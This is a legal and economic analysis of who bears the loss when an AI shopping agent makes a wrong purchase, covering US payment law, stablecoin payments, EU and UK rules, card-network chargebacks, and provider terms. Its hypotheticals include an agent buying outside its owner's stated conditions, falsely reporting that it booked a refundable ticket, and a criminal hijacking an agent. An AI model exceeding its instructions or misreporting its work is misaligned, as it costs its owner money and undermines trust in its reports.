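Written limits are more useful. A bank can hold the customer to an unauthorised order only if it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting the orders it may accept. If the manufacturer has agreed with its bank that the agent's orders may not exceed $10,000, and the bank sends $56,000 anyway, the bank cannot rely on the security procedure alone. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings has no such effect. Companies that use purchasing agents therefore have good reason to give their banks the same limits they give the agent.

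Paying by business credit card can be safer because Regulation Z's $50 cap on liability for unauthorized charges also applies to cards issued to companies. However, a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms with its issuer. The right to hold the issuer responsible for a claim against the seller covers only consumer purchases.

### One stablecoin payment

Some agents can pay without a bank or a card network. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402, a protocol that lets software pay a website in stablecoins. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web set aside for future use. If the airline accepted x402, the purchase would run like this:

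1. The traveller's agent requests the ticket from the airline's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address that should receive the money.
3. The agent signs a transfer of 560 coins with the key to her digital wallet and sends it with a second request.
4. The airline, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns the coins.
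5. Once the ledger shows the transfer, the airline issues the ticket.

This leaves the traveller with nobody to ask for a reversal, because her wallet has no issuer that could credit her account and recover the money from the airline's bank. Once the coins are at the airline's address, only someone with the airline's key can send them back. The airline may choose to return them, and a court could order it to pay her, but x402 has no refund step that she can trigger.

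A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze coins. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, most platforms do this only when a court or law enforcement agency requests it. A freeze might help the victim of a large theft if the police act before the thief exchanges the coins, but a traveller whose agent booked the wrong fare cannot expect the police to get involved.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, does not fill this gap. It requires issuers to back their coins fully with cash and other safe assets, publish their redemption policies, and be able to freeze coins under a lawful order. Its main requirements take effect by January 2027. These rules protect people against a stablecoin losing its value. Whoever holds the coins has the right to exchange them for dollars, and after the purchase the airline holds them. FBT Gibbons finds nothing in federal stablecoin legislation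 that gives consumers dispute rights like those in Regulation E.

The law firm also concludes that Regulation E does not apply to such a payment. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to treat some stablecoin payments as electronic fund transfers, but withdrew the proposal in May. The proposal would mainly have helped victims of theft, because a traveller who gave her agent the key to her wallet would still have faced the exclusion for furnished access.

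An owner might not know that her agent paid in stablecoins. Merchants pay fees on card sales, so an airline could offer $10 off for paying in stablecoins, and an agent told to find the lowest price might accept, giving up the owner's card protections for $10. That may be sensible for a 20-cent data purchase, which nobody would dispute, but for a flight she would do better to restrict the agent to cards.

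### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's current rules, the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may owe up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. She has up to 13 months to report the payment. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, but it limits the payer's liability to £35.

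If the traveller approved a mandate with a passkey, and her bank's terms treat that as consent to later purchases, the $560 payment is probably authorised. If the agent had paid $640 against a recorded limit of $600, she could argue that she never consented to that payment. Her argument would be stronger than in the US, where the exclusion for furnished access applies however far the agent exceeds its limits.

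In Europe, a customer whose gross negligence breaches her duty to keep her login safe has to bear the whole loss, and a bank could argue that giving the login to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent. Under Regulation E, carelessness does not raise a customer's share of a theft loss.

For most online payments, European banks must also check a customer's identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the check to a specific amount and payee. An owner who approves only an instruction has not yet seen the amount or payee, and an agent cannot receive a text-message code or supply a fingerprint. If a payment is unauthorised and the bank did not require this check, the customer owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently. European banks therefore have a strong reason to make owners approve each purchase.

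A customer can claim back even an authorised payment within eight weeks if the seller initiated it, she had not approved an exact amount, and the bill was higher than she could reasonably have expected. This right could help an owner whose agent agreed to an open-ended hotel bill, but it would not help the traveller, because $560 was less than she expected to pay.

A separate law, the Consumer Credit Act, limits a British credit cardholder's loss from theft to £35, even if she was grossly careless. Its Section 75 also lets her hold the card company responsible for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Because Section 75 covers misrepresentation and has no 100-mile condition, a British customer in Moffatt's position could take his case to his card company. In both the EU and the UK, people can return most goods bought online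 within 14 days for any reason. That right would cover many authorised but unwanted purchases, such as the wrong shoes, but not airline tickets.

The EU is replacing its directive with a Payment Services Regulation. A European Parliament committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, when the text still needed Parliament's final approval and publication (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so banks will not have to follow it before the second half of 2028. The regulation also links a bank's failure to monitor payments to its duty to refund customers,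 which should help victims of fraud more than owners whose agents misread a fare.

A separate EU proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, does cover shopping agents. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026. As Chargeflow describes Article 26, agent providers would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the provider earns a fee for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting she had chosen. Using an agent would not waive any consumer rights. The proposal would give the traveller a better chance to catch the wrong fare, but it would not create a new right to a refund from her bank.

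The UK government is considering changes to the refund rules. HM Treasury (2026) asked in *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* whether the law on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments needs updating for payments made by AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

### The dispute over consumer liability

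The Consumer Bankers Association, an American banking trade group, warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that customers may have to pay for their agents' errors, and that the sums could be large. The paper came out of a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer groups in autumn 2025. It calls the exclusion for furnished access a "trap", because someone who shares a login or a software key with an agent could unknowingly become liable for the full loss. It also expects some agents to move payments to new systems, such as stablecoins, that are cheaper but have fewer protections.

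The association represents retail banks, which would have to pay if regulators treated agent errors as unauthorised payments. Its paper does not propose treating them that way. It describes immediate changes to the law as unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests private rules that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. People at the meeting had other ideas, including state licences for agent providers, a right to dispute an agent's decision and see the data behind it, and a ban on kickbacks from merchants. Only a small minority wanted new legislation on agent payments.

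Some bank lawyers have the opposite worry. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same law. Both warnings could prove right, because the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. If it cannot show that the customer gave an agent access, it may have to refund her even though the exclusion would have covered the payment. Investigating a $30 purchase can also cost more than refunding it.

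Consumer groups argue that existing rights must survive. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of the House Financial Services Committee in August that consumer protection law "plainly applies regardless of whether a company uses AI". It urged them to reject safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability, and to monitor closely how the law is applied to AI agents. The letter was not a direct reply to the bankers, and it does not answer their hardest point. Regulation E can apply in full and still leave the traveller with the loss, because the exclusion is part of the regulation. In *Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Rust (2026) points out that Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act almost fifty years ago.

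Closing the gap would probably take a new rule or at least a new official comment. According to Chargeflow, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March 2026 to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. Such a rule would have to define "error". A definition that covered any purchase an owner disliked would make banks reimburse people who merely preferred a different flight. If the rule covered only breaches of a recorded limit, the traveller would recover her $560 only if her mandate included the word "refundable".

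US officials have so far commented on AI agents but made no rules for them. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said in September that trust was the biggest barrier to shopping by agent and that liability was among the unsolved problems. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. For now, FBT Gibbons points out, a bank that receives a complaint like the traveller's has to decide for itself whether to treat it as an unauthorised payment, a billing error or a dispute under card network rules.

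## How card network rules divide a disputed purchase

Besides relying on the law, the traveller's card bank can start a chargeback, which reverses the card payment and takes the $560 back from the airline through the airline's bank. The card networks write the chargeback rules, which cover both debit and credit cards. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a disputed agent purchase mostly follows the same rules as any other online card sale.

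### A chargeback, step by step

1. The traveller tells her issuer what went wrong. On a Visa card she usually has 120 days, and in some cases up to 540, according to Chargeflow. She may therefore still have time for a chargeback after missing the 60-day deadline in Regulation Z.
2. The issuer picks the dispute category that matches her complaint. The two that matter most here are fraud, where the cardholder says she did not authorise the payment, and "not as described", where she accepts the payment but says she got the wrong thing.
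3. The issuer credits her account and sends the chargeback through the network.
4. The acquirer takes the $560 from the airline. At the payment company Adyen, this usually happens a few days after the merchant receives notice of the dispute.
5. The airline accepts the loss or sends evidence against the claim. Adyen gives merchants nine days to answer a Visa dispute over a payment processed locally in the US or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere.
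6. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it agrees with the airline, the airline gets its money back and the traveller loses the credit, unless the law entitles her to keep it. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide the case and charge a fee, normally to the side that loses.

Each chargeback costs a merchant an average of $128 in outside fees and staff time, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025), while US banks spend about $9 to $10 on each dispute. An airline that loses the traveller's case is therefore out about $688, minus whatever it earns by reselling the seat. For a $30 purchase, the average handling cost is about four times the price, so a merchant may save money by refunding the buyer as soon as she complains, even if it would have won the dispute.

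### One mistake, two kinds of claim

The dispute category depends on what the cardholder says rather than what the agent did. If the traveller disputes the non-refundable ticket, the airline could receive a fraud claim (Visa's code 10.4 or Mastercard's 4837) or a complaint about the product (Visa's 13.3 or Mastercard's 4853).

| What she tells her bank | How the agent paid | Category | Who probably pays |
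|---|---|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | Through a network's agent programme, with a token and authentication | Fraud | The issuer, or the traveller if the issuer concludes that the agent was acting for her |
| "I never authorised this" | With her card number at an ordinary checkout | Fraud | The airline, unless it can prove she authorised the purchase |
| "My agent bought this, but I asked for a refundable ticket" | Either way | Not as described | The airline, unless it shows that it sold what it advertised; then the traveller |

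Only the last statement is accurate, and it is probably her weakest claim. A "not as described" dispute normally depends on whether the merchant supplied what it advertised, so the airline should win if its page said "non-refundable". She would have a better chance if she said she never authorised the purchase, especially if the airline has little evidence that the agent was hers. Merchants call a false claim of this kind "friendly fraud", although some cardholders will make it honestly because they don't recognise a charge for something their agent bought weeks earlier.

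Banks already handle many claims that the cardholder did not authorize a purchase. Chargebacks under code 4837, Mastercard's code for these claims, made up 41% of Mastercard chargebacks at the acquirer Elavon in 2024, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions*.

The choice of category also affects whether the issuer loses money. If the purchase was authenticated, the issuer usually bears a fraud loss, but it can pass the loss from a successful "not as described" claim to the airline. The issuer therefore has a reason to treat a vague complaint as one about the ticket rather than as fraud.

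Chargeflow advises merchants to show that the order matched both their own listing and the owner's mandate. When a person buys a ticket herself, nobody expects the airline to prove that it was the one she wanted. If issuers start to require a match with the mandate, the airline could bear the loss from an agent's mistake even though it described the fare correctly.

Some bad purchases would pass both comparisons. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that is within all of its owner's limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The airline described the flight correctly and the agent followed its instructions, yet the ticket is close to useless. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out that none of the published evidence categories covers whether a purchase was what the buyer meant.

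### When a fraud loss moves to the issuer

In an online sale the merchant normally bears the loss from fraud, because nobody has checked a physical card. The merchant can move that loss to the issuer by letting the issuer check the buyer's identity before the payment goes through. This liability shift gives merchants a reason to accept an extra step at checkout.

The usual way to check an online buyer's identity is a protocol called 3-D Secure. The merchant's software sends the issuer up to 150 pieces of data about the purchase, such as the device, the browser and the location. If the data look normal, the issuer approves the buyer without her noticing. If they look odd, the issuer sends her a challenge, such as a texted code or a fingerprint request.

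An agent tends to fail at both stages, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains. Its request comes from a data centre, with no typing rhythm or screen touches, so the issuer's software detects signs of a bot and sends a challenge. The agent cannot answer it, and the checkout times out. The airline then loses the sale or, where the law allows, takes the payment without the check and keeps the fraud risk.

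There are two partial workarounds. A merchant can sometimes request authentication while the cardholder is away, if it can link the request to a mandate she authenticated earlier. 3-D Secure also exempts corporate purchases made with virtual cards or cards held by a third party. FBT Gibbons notes that neither was designed for consumers' shopping agents, and that approval rates vary a lot between issuers.

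Part of the difficulty is how card networks classify payments. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the cardholder authenticates the first payment, and later payments carry a code that links back to it. If an agent pays an airline its owner has never used while the owner is asleep, the payment fits neither category, because the owner takes no part in the purchase and there is no earlier payment to that airline to link to.

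The networks' agent programmes avoid this by moving the identity check away from the merchant's checkout. The owner proves who she is to the agent provider or wallet, and the network issues a payment token for the agent to use. Suresh writes that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk under existing token rules if the agent authenticates properly and the network issues the token correctly. According to Chargeflow, a label or signature identifying the agent does not by itself shift the loss.

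That early check helps disprove a claim that a thief set up the agent. It does not show that the agent followed its instructions, and no liability shift yet covers an agent's failure to do so.

### Visa's rules for agent platforms

Visa's public rulebook had no section on AI agents until this year. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent purchases to 18 April 2026. Section 4.1.23, which covered "Visa Mobile" in Visa (2024), is titled "Agentic Platform Requirements" in the edition of 24 October 2026. The table follows Chargeflow's summary of its main rules.

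| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the traveller's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.23.3 | The cardholder's consent and an identity check before the agent stores a card or acts; instructions must have an expiry date | Shows that she appointed this agent |
| 4.1.23.4 | Purchases only within the cardholder's criteria, using the token issued for the agent | The provider broke this rule if "refundable" was one of her criteria |
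| 4.1.23.8 | An order confirmation that stays available for at least 120 days | Gives her a chance to notice the fare conditions, if the confirmation includes them |
| 4.1.23.9 | Consent to repeat purchases, which lasts until she changes or cancels it or it expires | None, because she bought one ticket |
| 4.1.23.10 | The cardholder is responsible for any action of the agent provider, as if she had made the payment | Her issuer can treat the purchase as her own |
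| 4.1.23.11 | Visa may disqualify a provider from the programme | May deter careless providers, but does not return her $560 |

Together these rules require the agent provider to buy correctly but leave the cardholder to pay for a wrong purchase. If the traveller's criteria included "refundable", her provider broke rule 4.1.23.4, but she would still be responsible for the purchase under rule 4.1.23.10. Visa can punish the provider, but according to Chargeflow, no network rule makes an agent platform liable for a chargeback.

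The outcome also depends heavily on what counts as her criteria. Visa's rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, refer to "cardholder-defined payment instructions". As with a mandate, a wish she mentioned only in conversation may not count unless the provider recorded it.

The 120-day minimum for order confirmations is short for travel. The provider could delete the confirmation for a ticket bought on 10 March on 8 July, before an August flight. Visa allows up to 540 days for a dispute in some cases, so an airline that relies on the provider's copy could lose that evidence before a dispute arrives.

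### Why the rulebook cannot take away legal rights

Cardholders are not parties to the card network's rules, so a rule that makes "the cardholder" responsible does not settle the matter by itself. Visa describes its rules as governing the participation of its "financial institution clients", and tells cardholders with a question about a transaction to contact their issuer. The rule can apply to the traveller only through her card agreement, which cannot remove the refund rights she has by law.

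Regulation Z probably gives her no refund for the non-refundable ticket, because she let the agent use her card. Visa's rule also treats the purchase as hers.

If the airline sold the fare as refundable and then refused to refund it, the traveller should still be able to dispute the charge as not as described. Visa's rule treats her as if she had made the payment herself, and a person who bought the ticket without an agent could dispute it on that ground.

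The law and Visa's rules conflict most sharply when a criminal hijacks the agent. Suppose the criminal makes it spend $900 on its owner's credit card. If a court regards that as unauthorised use, the owner owes at most $50, whatever Visa's rules provide, and the issuer must absorb the other $850 or recover it from someone else. The merchant would cite rule 4.1.23.10, under which the order counts as the cardholder's own because it came through a registered provider. The issuer could then be unable to recover the $850 from either the cardholder, because of the law, or the merchant, because of the rule. That section of Visa's rules contains no dispute procedure, and Chargeflow finds nothing in it on how an issuer should weigh the rule in a particular case.

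The rule is more likely to reduce protections that the networks offer voluntarily. Visa's core rules have long included "Zero Liability", under which cardholders do not pay even the $50 that the law allows. It covers unauthorised payments, so fewer payments qualify if every action by a registered provider counts as the cardholder's own.

### Mastercard's position

Mastercard's public rules contain no equivalent. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's Transaction Processing Rules, and TinyFish found no agent-specific dispute code in Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide. Mastercard instead deals with agents through its Agent Pay programme, which registers them and issues their tokens. In September 2025, Mastercard said it would enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season.

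A bank handling the traveller's complaint about a Mastercard payment therefore has to work from general categories. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) lists goods or services "Not as Described or Defective" and has a separate heading for travel services, but neither heading mentions buying through an agent. This may leave the traveller slightly better off, since no public Mastercard rule makes her responsible for everything her agent does. But her issuer can still argue that she authorised the agent, and the result is harder to predict than with Visa. Mastercard may have settled more of these questions in private contracts with banks and agent providers.

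### The evidence merchants lose

Merchants usually contest a fraud claim by showing that the cardholder was at the checkout, using her internet address, a record of her device, and the pages she viewed before paying. When an agent buys, the address and device often belong to the agent provider, and there may be no browsing history.

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 procedure lets a merchant rebut a fraud claim by matching the disputed order to earlier orders that the cardholder did not dispute. The match uses details such as the IP address, device and account. If the traveller booked her previous flights from her own phone, those bookings may not match one her agent made from its provider's servers.

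Davis Wright Tremaine expects that merchants without an accepted way to prove authorisation will rely on fraud controls that block agents. This protects merchants from chargebacks, but they also lose honest customers.

A signed mandate or a wallet's approval record could replace some of the missing evidence. According to Chargeflow's summary of the ChatGPT Wallet terms, the buyer's approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown before checkout. An airline could use that record to prove that the traveller approved the flight and the $560 charge. The summary doesn't list refund conditions, so the record might not prove that she saw them.

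The airline can also create evidence by immediately emailing the traveller with "non-refundable" at the top. She may then cancel within the first 24 hours, when many fares still allow it. If she does nothing, the email makes a later claim of surprise less believable, though it does not prove that she consented to the purchase.

### How agent orders raise a merchant's dispute ratio

Card networks also monitor how many disputes each merchant attracts relative to its sales. A merchant above the threshold can face fees or lose its ability to take cards, on top of any losses from individual disputes.

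Let *s* be the share of orders that come from agents, *a* the percentage of those that buyers dispute, and *b* the percentage for all other orders. The overall dispute rate is then

rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Chargeflow works through an invented example in which agents place 10% of orders, and buyers dispute 6% of those orders and 0.6% of the rest. The overall dispute rate is 0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 0.6% = 1.14%. A merchant with 50,000 orders a month would face 300 disputes over agent orders and 270 over the rest, so agent orders would account for more than half of the disputes. No public source gives a real dispute rate for agent orders.

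With the same invented rates, the merchant's dispute rate would reach 1.5% when agents placed about 17% of its orders. If buyers disputed only 3% of agent orders, it would reach 1.5% when agents placed 37.5% of orders.

The 1.5% line is where both large networks start to act, but they count differently:

| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| What the network counts | Fraud reports plus disputes | Chargebacks |
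| What it divides by | Online and other card-not-present sales | The previous month's payments |
| First trigger | 1.5%, with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month | 1.5%, with at least 100 chargebacks a month |
| Smallest merchant affected at exactly 1.5% | About 100,000 sales a month | About 6,700 payments a month |

Visa's figures are for the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific. Visa lowered its threshold from 2.2% in April 2026, according to The Paypers, so merchants have less room for agent disputes than they had a year ago. Visa's minimum count protects small shops more than Mastercard's does.

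Because Visa adds fraud reports to disputes, one complaint of fraud can count twice before Visa applies its exclusions, while a "not as described" complaint counts once. The traveller's choice of words could therefore affect the airline's ratio as well as who pays for the ticket. Neither network makes an allowance for disputes that an agent caused, and a dispute still counts if a vendor's guarantee reimburses the merchant.

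### The merchants' complaint and the banks' reply

Merchants argue that they pay for mistakes they could not see. The airline received a valid order for a fare it had described correctly, and had no access to the conversation in which the traveller asked for a refundable one. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a similar objection from the dispute company Chargebacks911, that chargeback rules assume a person decided to buy. Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow, like Worldpay, sell services to worried merchants, but their basic point still holds, because the merchant's money goes back to the issuer before anyone looks at the merchant's evidence.

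Goodwin notes that large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass the risk of authorisation disputes to the agent platform, while smaller merchants rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

Banks can reply that they could not see the mistake either. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion of this problem in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Issuers also pay for fraud on authenticated purchases, and an acquirer bears the loss if a merchant goes out of business before repaying a chargeback. If agent disputes became too expensive, banks could stop customers from using their cards with agents, and merchants would lose sales.

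The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the merchant should pay. The merchant can write clear fare conditions and send a prompt confirmation, but neither would have corrected an agent that read the word "non-refundable" and bought the ticket anyway. The agent provider's software had both the traveller's instruction and the airline's offer at the same time, yet the chargeback process gives no one a way to recover the loss from the provider. A New York enforcement attorney argued at the conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Under the current network rules, a merchant or bank that wants a provider to pay needs a contract with the provider or a claim that a court will accept.

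## Claims against the agent's provider and the model's developer

The traveller has a contract with her agent provider, which the airline and the banks usually lack. If her bank refuses to refund the $560, she can ask the provider to pay. Her chances depend first on the terms she accepted when she signed up.

### Responsibility for purchases in providers' terms

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, anyone who uses the company's dots is "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". Users must also set clear instructions and suitable limits, review what the agent does, watch their accounts, and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

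Park (2026) summarises the Wallet's own terms for a Korean developer forum in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*. An owner's approval covers only the details on her screen, and OpenAI has to ask again if anything important changes before payment. The merchant handles refunds and the card issuer handles disputes, so OpenAI does neither. The Wallet accepts only US credit cards, so its users at least avoid the weaker rules for debit cards.

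The limit on what an approval covers could help an owner. Suppose the traveller approves a refundable ticket at $595 and the agent buys the non-refundable one at $560. She never approved that purchase, so she can argue that it was not made on her behalf. Her argument is much weaker if she approved the $560 ticket on a screen that left out the fare conditions, because the ticket matches everything the screen showed.

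Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make the user responsible for all "Actions", defined as steps that Claude takes on the user's behalf. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and raised concerns about how they deal with responsibility, liability and rights.

A clause like this may not release the provider completely. The traveller could read it to mean only that she must pay the airline, and courts tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them. But she would still need to identify a promise the provider broke. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, offer the service "as is", with no warranty that it will be accurate or error-free.

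Those terms also cap what she can recover at $100 or the amount she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. At $20 a month for a full year, the cap is $240, less than half the price of the ticket. Someone who joined three months ago has paid only $60, so the $100 minimum applies. At $200 a month for a year, the cap would be $2,400, enough to cover the flight. The cap applies to all claims combined, so a second bad purchase would not raise it.

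OpenAI also excludes indirect losses. The traveller would argue that her loss was direct, because she lost the price of a ticket she never asked for. OpenAI could answer that the ticket was worth roughly what she paid, and that she lost the money only because she later cancelled.

Most disputes have to go to private arbitration after a 60-day attempt to settle. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people are likely to think about a future flight then. The terms also ban class actions, so if the same software error cost 10,000 owners $560 each, or $5.6 million in total, each would have to claim separately. If 25 or more claimants bring similar cases through the same lawyers, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50.

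The traveller's best route is probably small-claims court, where she can sue without going through arbitration or the 60-day wait. California's small-claims courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500. The damages cap would still apply unless the judge found a reason to set it aside.

### Which of these limits may fail

OpenAI's terms limit its liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs the terms, and it does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, deliberate injury or violations of law. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that, for deliberate injury, this rule bars caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. The ruling might help an owner whose provider had secretly steered her to a worse deal, but it would not help the traveller, because a misread fare is not deliberate.

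California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans several kinds of misleading claims about services, and consumers cannot sign away their rights under it. If a provider advertised that its agent always follows instructions, an owner who relied on that could have a legal claim despite the terms of service. The ban on class actions is harder to challenge, because the US Supreme Court decided in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law generally protects such clauses.

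European consumers have more protection. OpenAI has a separate contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a company's liability for poor performance.

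Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive, requires a digital service to match its description and to do what people normally use such services for. An "as is" clause cannot remove that duty. But the directive's own remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract. The traveller could get back part of her subscription that way, but whether she could recover the $560 would depend on her country's rules on damages.

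In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act requires a company to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. A contract term cannot cap the company's liability below the price the customer paid for the service, and a higher cap must still be fair. A cap of one year's fees might therefore be enforceable if a court found it fair.

### When the provider rents its model

If the traveller uses a small shopping service that runs on another company's model, the service may have to compensate her under its contract with her, then try to recover the money under its contract with the model developer. OpenAI offers both kinds of contract. The table's figures for businesses come from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary that an AI model produced and no person checked. The exception is the indemnity (a promise to cover someone's losses from a claim), which is in the *Service terms*.

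| | Person using OpenAI's own agent | Business building an agent on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Most the customer can recover | One year's fees or $100, whichever is greater | One year's fees |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration or small-claims court | Binding arbitration |
| What OpenAI will indemnify | Nothing | Claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property |

The indemnity does not cover a wrong purchase. Suppose the shopping service pays $50,000 a year for its model, and an update to that model makes the agent buy 200 non-refundable tickets at $560 each, for a total loss of $112,000. Even if the service proved that the developer was at fault, it could recover no more than $50,000. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its products from its indemnities, so a business that builds on an early release has even less cover.

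This division of losses has a practical justification. A developer sells the same model to companies that use it to write poems and to companies that use it to move money, and it cannot see the spending limits, card tokens or approval screens that each one uses. If it had to cover losses on every purchase, it would probably raise prices for all of them or ban purchases. The justification is weaker for errors that only the developer can fix, such as a model's tendency to forget a stated condition.

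The traveller has no contract with the developer, but her contract with the service may still limit the developer's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms extend its liability limits to its suppliers and licensors, and a shopping service could include the same clause to cover the company that supplies its model.

### The economic loss rule

An owner who cannot win under the contract can try tort law instead. To prove negligence, the traveller would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused her loss. She might have good evidence of carelessness if, for example, the provider's own tests had shown that the agent sometimes dropped conditions, and the provider still let it buy tickets without a check.

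She would struggle to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Under the economic loss rule, American courts usually reject a negligence claim when the claimant has lost only money, with no injury to a person and no damage to other property. If her agent had turned off her heating to save on bills and a pipe had burst, she could sue for the damage to her floor, but a non-refundable ticket has not damaged any of her property.

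The economic loss rule also restricts product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship operators sued over defective turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected their tort claims, leaving them to seek any recovery under their contracts. Courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product, but even if a court decided that it did, the owner's claim would still be subject to the economic loss rule.

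California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a service in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner alleged that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loans. The court held that he could not sue for negligence, because his claim arose from the loan contract and his losses were economic. An agent provider would argue that the traveller's claim also arises from a contract and involves only economic losses.

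Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, one careless act can cost a vast number of people money, so without a limit a company's liability could be far out of proportion to its mistake. Second, people who have a contract can decide in advance who bears which risk and adjust the price. The second reason is persuasive when both parties are companies with lawyers, but much less so for the traveller, who could only accept the terms or go without the agent. The rule leaves her with a claim under her contract, which caps it at $240.

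The airline would face a similar obstacle if it lost a chargeback and sued the provider for negligence. It has no contract with the provider, but it too would have lost only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a nearby gas leak, even though they had no contract with the gas company.

One exception that could matter here lets clients sue lawyers, accountants and some other professionals for careless work that costs them money. To apply it to an agent provider, a court would have to find that the provider resembles a professional adviser. It might be reluctant to do so because the provider's terms warn users to check the agent's work.

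The other exception is negligent misrepresentation. Suppose the agent tells a traveller that it has booked a refundable ticket when the ticket is non-refundable, and she therefore lets the free 24-hour cancellation period pass. She has relied on a false statement, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot. She must also show that her reliance was reasonable, which is harder because under OpenAI's terms, users should not treat the model's output as their only source of truth. If the airline's confirmation email listed the ticket as non-refundable and she did not read it, that would hurt her case too.

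California's AB 316, a 2025 law, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault, and the law creates no new right to compensation. Because the law also covers users, the traveller could not use the autonomy defence if her agent harmed someone else. Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024, under which a company that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot blame generative AI in its defence.

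### What European product liability covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. A claimant has to prove a defect, her damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove one. Both the agent provider and the developer of a defective model inside the agent can be liable, and their terms of service cannot exclude this liability.

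The kinds of damage are limited, however:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, other than data used for work

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the traveller cannot use it to claim for her ticket. If the agent had deleted her family photographs while booking the flight, she could claim the cost of recovering them. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business could not claim for either loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a paid agent takes on the liability.

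An agent that was on the market before the deadline stays under the 1985 directive. A substantial update can bring it under the new directive, and AI companies replace their models often, so few agents should stay under the old one for long.

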